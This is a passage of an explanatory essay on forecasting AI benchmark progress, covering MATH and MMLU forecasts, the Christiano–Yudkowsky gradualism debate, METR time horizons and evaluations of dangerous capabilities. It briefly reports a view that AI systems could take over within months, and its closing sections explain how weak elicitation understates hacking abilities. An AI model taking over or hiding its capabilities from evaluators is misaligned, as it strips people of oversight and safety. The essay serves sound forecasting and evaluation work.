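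Better general methods also mattered. Prompting models to reason step by step and voting over many answers both became established during the forecast year. OpenAI's general model davinci-002 scored 19.1% in Lewkowycz and colleagues' tests, already above the forecast. The mathematical training raised scores more on a large model than on a small one, so a good share of the 25 points it added depended on having PaLM.

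Counting teams would have helped little, because a single team at Google produced the jump. The team published its paper on the day the forecasts closed. If the paper had appeared a day later, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

Researcher attention explains much less of the forecasting error on MMLU. Chinchilla, a general-purpose model, set the record by answering the questions after seeing a few examples. Forecasters had underestimated how fast such models were improving.

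### A forecast with effort written in

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 in an hour-long exercise with his research group. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) includes the question of how much people would work on MATH. He estimated that leading general language models appeared at a rate of 1.7 a year and major papers on mathematics at 1.1 a year. If such papers arrive at random, the chances of a year without any are

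e^(−1.7) ≈ 18% and e^(−1.1) ≈ 33%

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6% chance that neither kind appears. Steinhardt raised the figure to 12%, because if one kind doesn't appear, the other probably won't either, and because the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH. He then listed possible improvements and guessed what each would add.

His median forecast was 73%, and the actual record was 69.6%. If the record had kept rising at the previous period's pace, it would have reached about 85%. Extrapolation on this benchmark was therefore far too low before anyone made a serious attempt and far too high just afterwards. The slowdown is consistent with an earlier burst of easy gains, but it is weak evidence about effort because the new record holder, a version of GPT-4, had trained on only 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for the largest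 Minerva.

The contest rules, which did not allow calculators, also affected the result. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% using a tool for running code.

On MMLU, Steinhardt expected general improvements to matter most, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) concludes that they did. GPT-4 set the record with an ordinary prompt. Hypermind's forecasters were too low again. Their median was 72.5%, although simple arithmetic gave a higher figure. Minerva had beaten Chinchilla by 20.1 points on science and mathematics, which make up 19 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Taking the better model in each area would already have given

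67.5 + 20.1 × 19/57 = 74.2%

A larger set of forecasts suggests that expecting too little researcher attention is not the only reason people underestimate benchmark progress. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, commissioned the forecasts from the website Metaculus in 2019, and Prieto (2023) analysed them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Prieto found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the number of relevant publications. Either each publication achieved more than forecasters expected, or the publication counts did not include the important work.

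### Do jumps happen where few people work?

According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in September 2021 whether AI progress would be gradual, as Christiano argued, or sudden, as Yudkowsky expected. Christiano thought jumps were possible where few people work, because one well-funded team can quickly make all the easy gains. He expected progress to become smoother as a technology becomes valuable and more people compete to improve it. Yudkowsky answered that a single missing idea can make a system suddenly much more capable, however many people are looking for it. His main example was human intelligence, which appeared without any intermediate species that could build half a spaceship.

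They tested their views on Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, far sooner than most people expected. Christiano pointed out that few people had worked on Go programs before, and that DeepMind put in much more engineering effort than any earlier team. He still had to raise his estimate of the jump. AlphaZero, a successor, was about 3,200 rating points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, which would put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for faster hardware and an exaggerated rating scale, Christiano settled on about ten years.

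A ten-year gap fits Christiano's account if Go was neglected, but he had no estimate of what a crowded field would have achieved. The account also depends on how a field is defined, and a forecaster who can choose the definition after a jump can call almost any field neglected. For example, few people worked on Go programs, but many worked on the neural networks that AlphaGo used.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one prediction they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. Christiano warned in advance that the result would reveal little about crowded areas, because few people had invested in AI systems that prove theorems.

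Yudkowsky was closer. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for gold (The Express Tribune, *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest*, 2025). A year later, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

The outcome doesn't settle the argument about attention. By 2025 mathematics had gone from a neglected problem to one of the areas that developers targeted most, and Christiano's account allows for a jump in that case. But the winning models were general-purpose. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that the result did not come from a narrow method built for the task. A forecaster who had counted only specialists in theorem proving would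 have missed the work that produced it. Progress was also fairly gradual once it began, with silver in 2024, gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026.

Smooth progress can still be fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

### Extending METR's time horizons

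Many current forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead called the time horizon the best single piece of evidence about coding automation. Two of them shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 and the other to 4.5. A hundredfold increase in the horizon takes 6.6 doublings, which is about 37 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 27 at 4. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, measured at 80% success, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that brings the date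 forward another six months.

The group soon became less satisfied with the method. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether the doublings will come faster over time. The group therefore added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

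Extending a time horizon trend also assumes that effort will keep growing. Suppose half of the growth rate comes from growth in the number of people and computers at work. If that number stopped growing, the doubling time would rise from four months to eight, and the hundredfold increase would take 53 months. METR's tasks mostly involve software, which companies have worked hard to automate, and horizons in other domains can be far shorter.

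So far, forecasts of AI capability have more often been too low than too high. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast time horizons for 2026. By early March, her forecast already looked too conservative, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*.

### What an index can average out

Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks, using the method of Ho and colleagues. They extended its trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and predicted a rise as large as three steps from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To make this easier to interpret, they converted capability C to a time horizon:

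time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. It gives a forecast horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because small differences in pace compound. After three years, growth at the high estimate of 0.67 units a year leads to a horizon 11 times as long as growth at the low estimate of 0.45. Ho and colleagues caution that the extrapolation ignores what drives the trend, so it has no term for effort.

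An index does reduce the effect of events on one benchmark, such as a prize, a leaked test or a lucky record. It cannot remove attention that raises most scores together. If the errors on n benchmarks have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent benchmarks. With ρ = 0.3, twenty benchmarks are worth three, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. Even this calculation covers only errors that vary around zero. If growing effort adds five points to every score, it adds five points to the average too.

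Averaging benchmarks into an index also does not remove selection effects. People build new benchmarks when the old ones no longer separate the leading models, and they tend to build them for tasks where they expect progress. The index therefore follows the areas that attract attention.

### Scores without natural units

Critics of benchmark extrapolation object that most scores have no natural unit. A typical benchmark is a mixed collection of tasks, and the score is the share that a model completes. If many of the tasks are similar, learning one skill could produce a large jump in the score. If few are of medium difficulty, a large improvement in capability might barely change it.

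Suppose a record goes from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. Progress has slowed in percentage points, from 23 to 15, but it is steady in log-odds, at about 1.0 per step, and accelerating in odds, which rise from 1.0 to 2.7 to 7.3. A forecaster can't tell from the scores alone which curve to extend, and an effort term fitted to one scale will be wrong on another. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection about Go, suspecting that people could choose a measure in hindsight that made AlphaGo seem predictable.

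Combining benchmarks does not solve this, since a combined index needs its own assumption about how scores rise with capability. Time horizons are easier to interpret because human working time is a more natural unit, but that does not guarantee that the trend will continue. For most other benchmarks, it is safer to predict when a model will complete a particular task or beat a particular competitor than to predict how fast scores will rise.

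### Forecasts based on faster research

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its forecast, mainly because of an estimate of the current pace of research. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports METR's finding that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. The score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks.

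METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On that guess, AI makes progress

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of their well-known AI 2027 scenario. They now all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Previously, the most optimistic of them about the speed of progress had given even odds of its arriving before 2029.

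In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already passed a threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold is progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI.

These forecasts account for research effort explicitly, which is better than extending a curve. But the speed-up is estimated from benchmark scores, and most of the benchmarks in METR's index have clear goals and answers that a program can check, which makes them the easiest to train for. If Anthropic put more of its effort into them after October 2025, the index would overstate the acceleration on other tasks. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, though it removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

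### When effort no longer means people

Past estimates relate progress to the number of human researchers, a relation that cheap AI labour can break. In the idea production function with γ = 0.4, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast when research labour grows 3.8-fold. A laboratory could achieve this speed-up with the same staff if AI systems did the work of 2.8 additional researchers for each human. With γ = 0.2, the AI systems would have to do the work of 13 additional researchers for each human. In both cases, a forecaster who looked only at headcount would see no change in effort.

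AI labour also makes neglected benchmarks less likely to stay neglected, because work on them no longer depends on specialists taking an interest. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that next year's effort will resemble this year's. The supply of researchers may no longer limit how long effort can keep growing, though computing power still does, so predictions that a curve will soon flatten for lack of people are less reliable than they used to be.

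### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a weapon. If evaluators spend only a few days trying to elicit these abilities, a low score is as inconclusive as one on a neglected benchmark.

The difference can be large. On MATH, an evaluator who gave the largest PaLM model a standard prompt would have measured 8.8%, while further training, which produced Minerva, and voting raised the score to 50.3%. If the test had measured a dangerous capability and the limit had been 40%, the model would have passed with the standard prompt. Outsiders need a model's weights to retrain it but not to use voting, which alone doubled Minerva's odds of a correct answer.

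For some risks, even the voting score understates what a model can do. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva answered 27.6% of the problems correctly with one attempt and 43.4% with voting. Steinhardt notes that on at least 68% of the problems, at least one of its 256 attempts was correct, with sound reasoning. Someone who can easily check answers, for instance by testing whether an attack on a computer works, needs only one success among many attempts.

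Evaluators cannot apply these figures to hacking or biology, where the gap might be smaller or larger. They can estimate the gap for their own test by plotting the best score against the effort spent on elicitation. If the score is still rising when they stop, the best score is a lower limit on what the model can do, and they should leave a margin below any threshold.

### Steps for a forecaster

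1. Write down exactly what will count, including tools, training data and the number of attempts. On MATH in 2023, allowing code would soon have added almost 15 points.
2. Find out how many serious attempts lie behind the current record and when the last one took place. If there were only a few, allow for a much higher result.
3. Look for gains that are already available, such as combining two existing models or using a method that has worked on a similar test.
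4. Spend a few days improving an existing model's score. A large gain means that the old curve partly measured neglect.
5. Forecast effort separately, including the chance that nobody works on the benchmark. Count computing power for AI agents as well as people.
6. Calculate the result for several values of r and on at least two scales, and give the whole range.
7. Record the reasons along with the numbers, and check both afterwards. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast for MATH was close, but when he reviewed his reasoning he found that he had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data.
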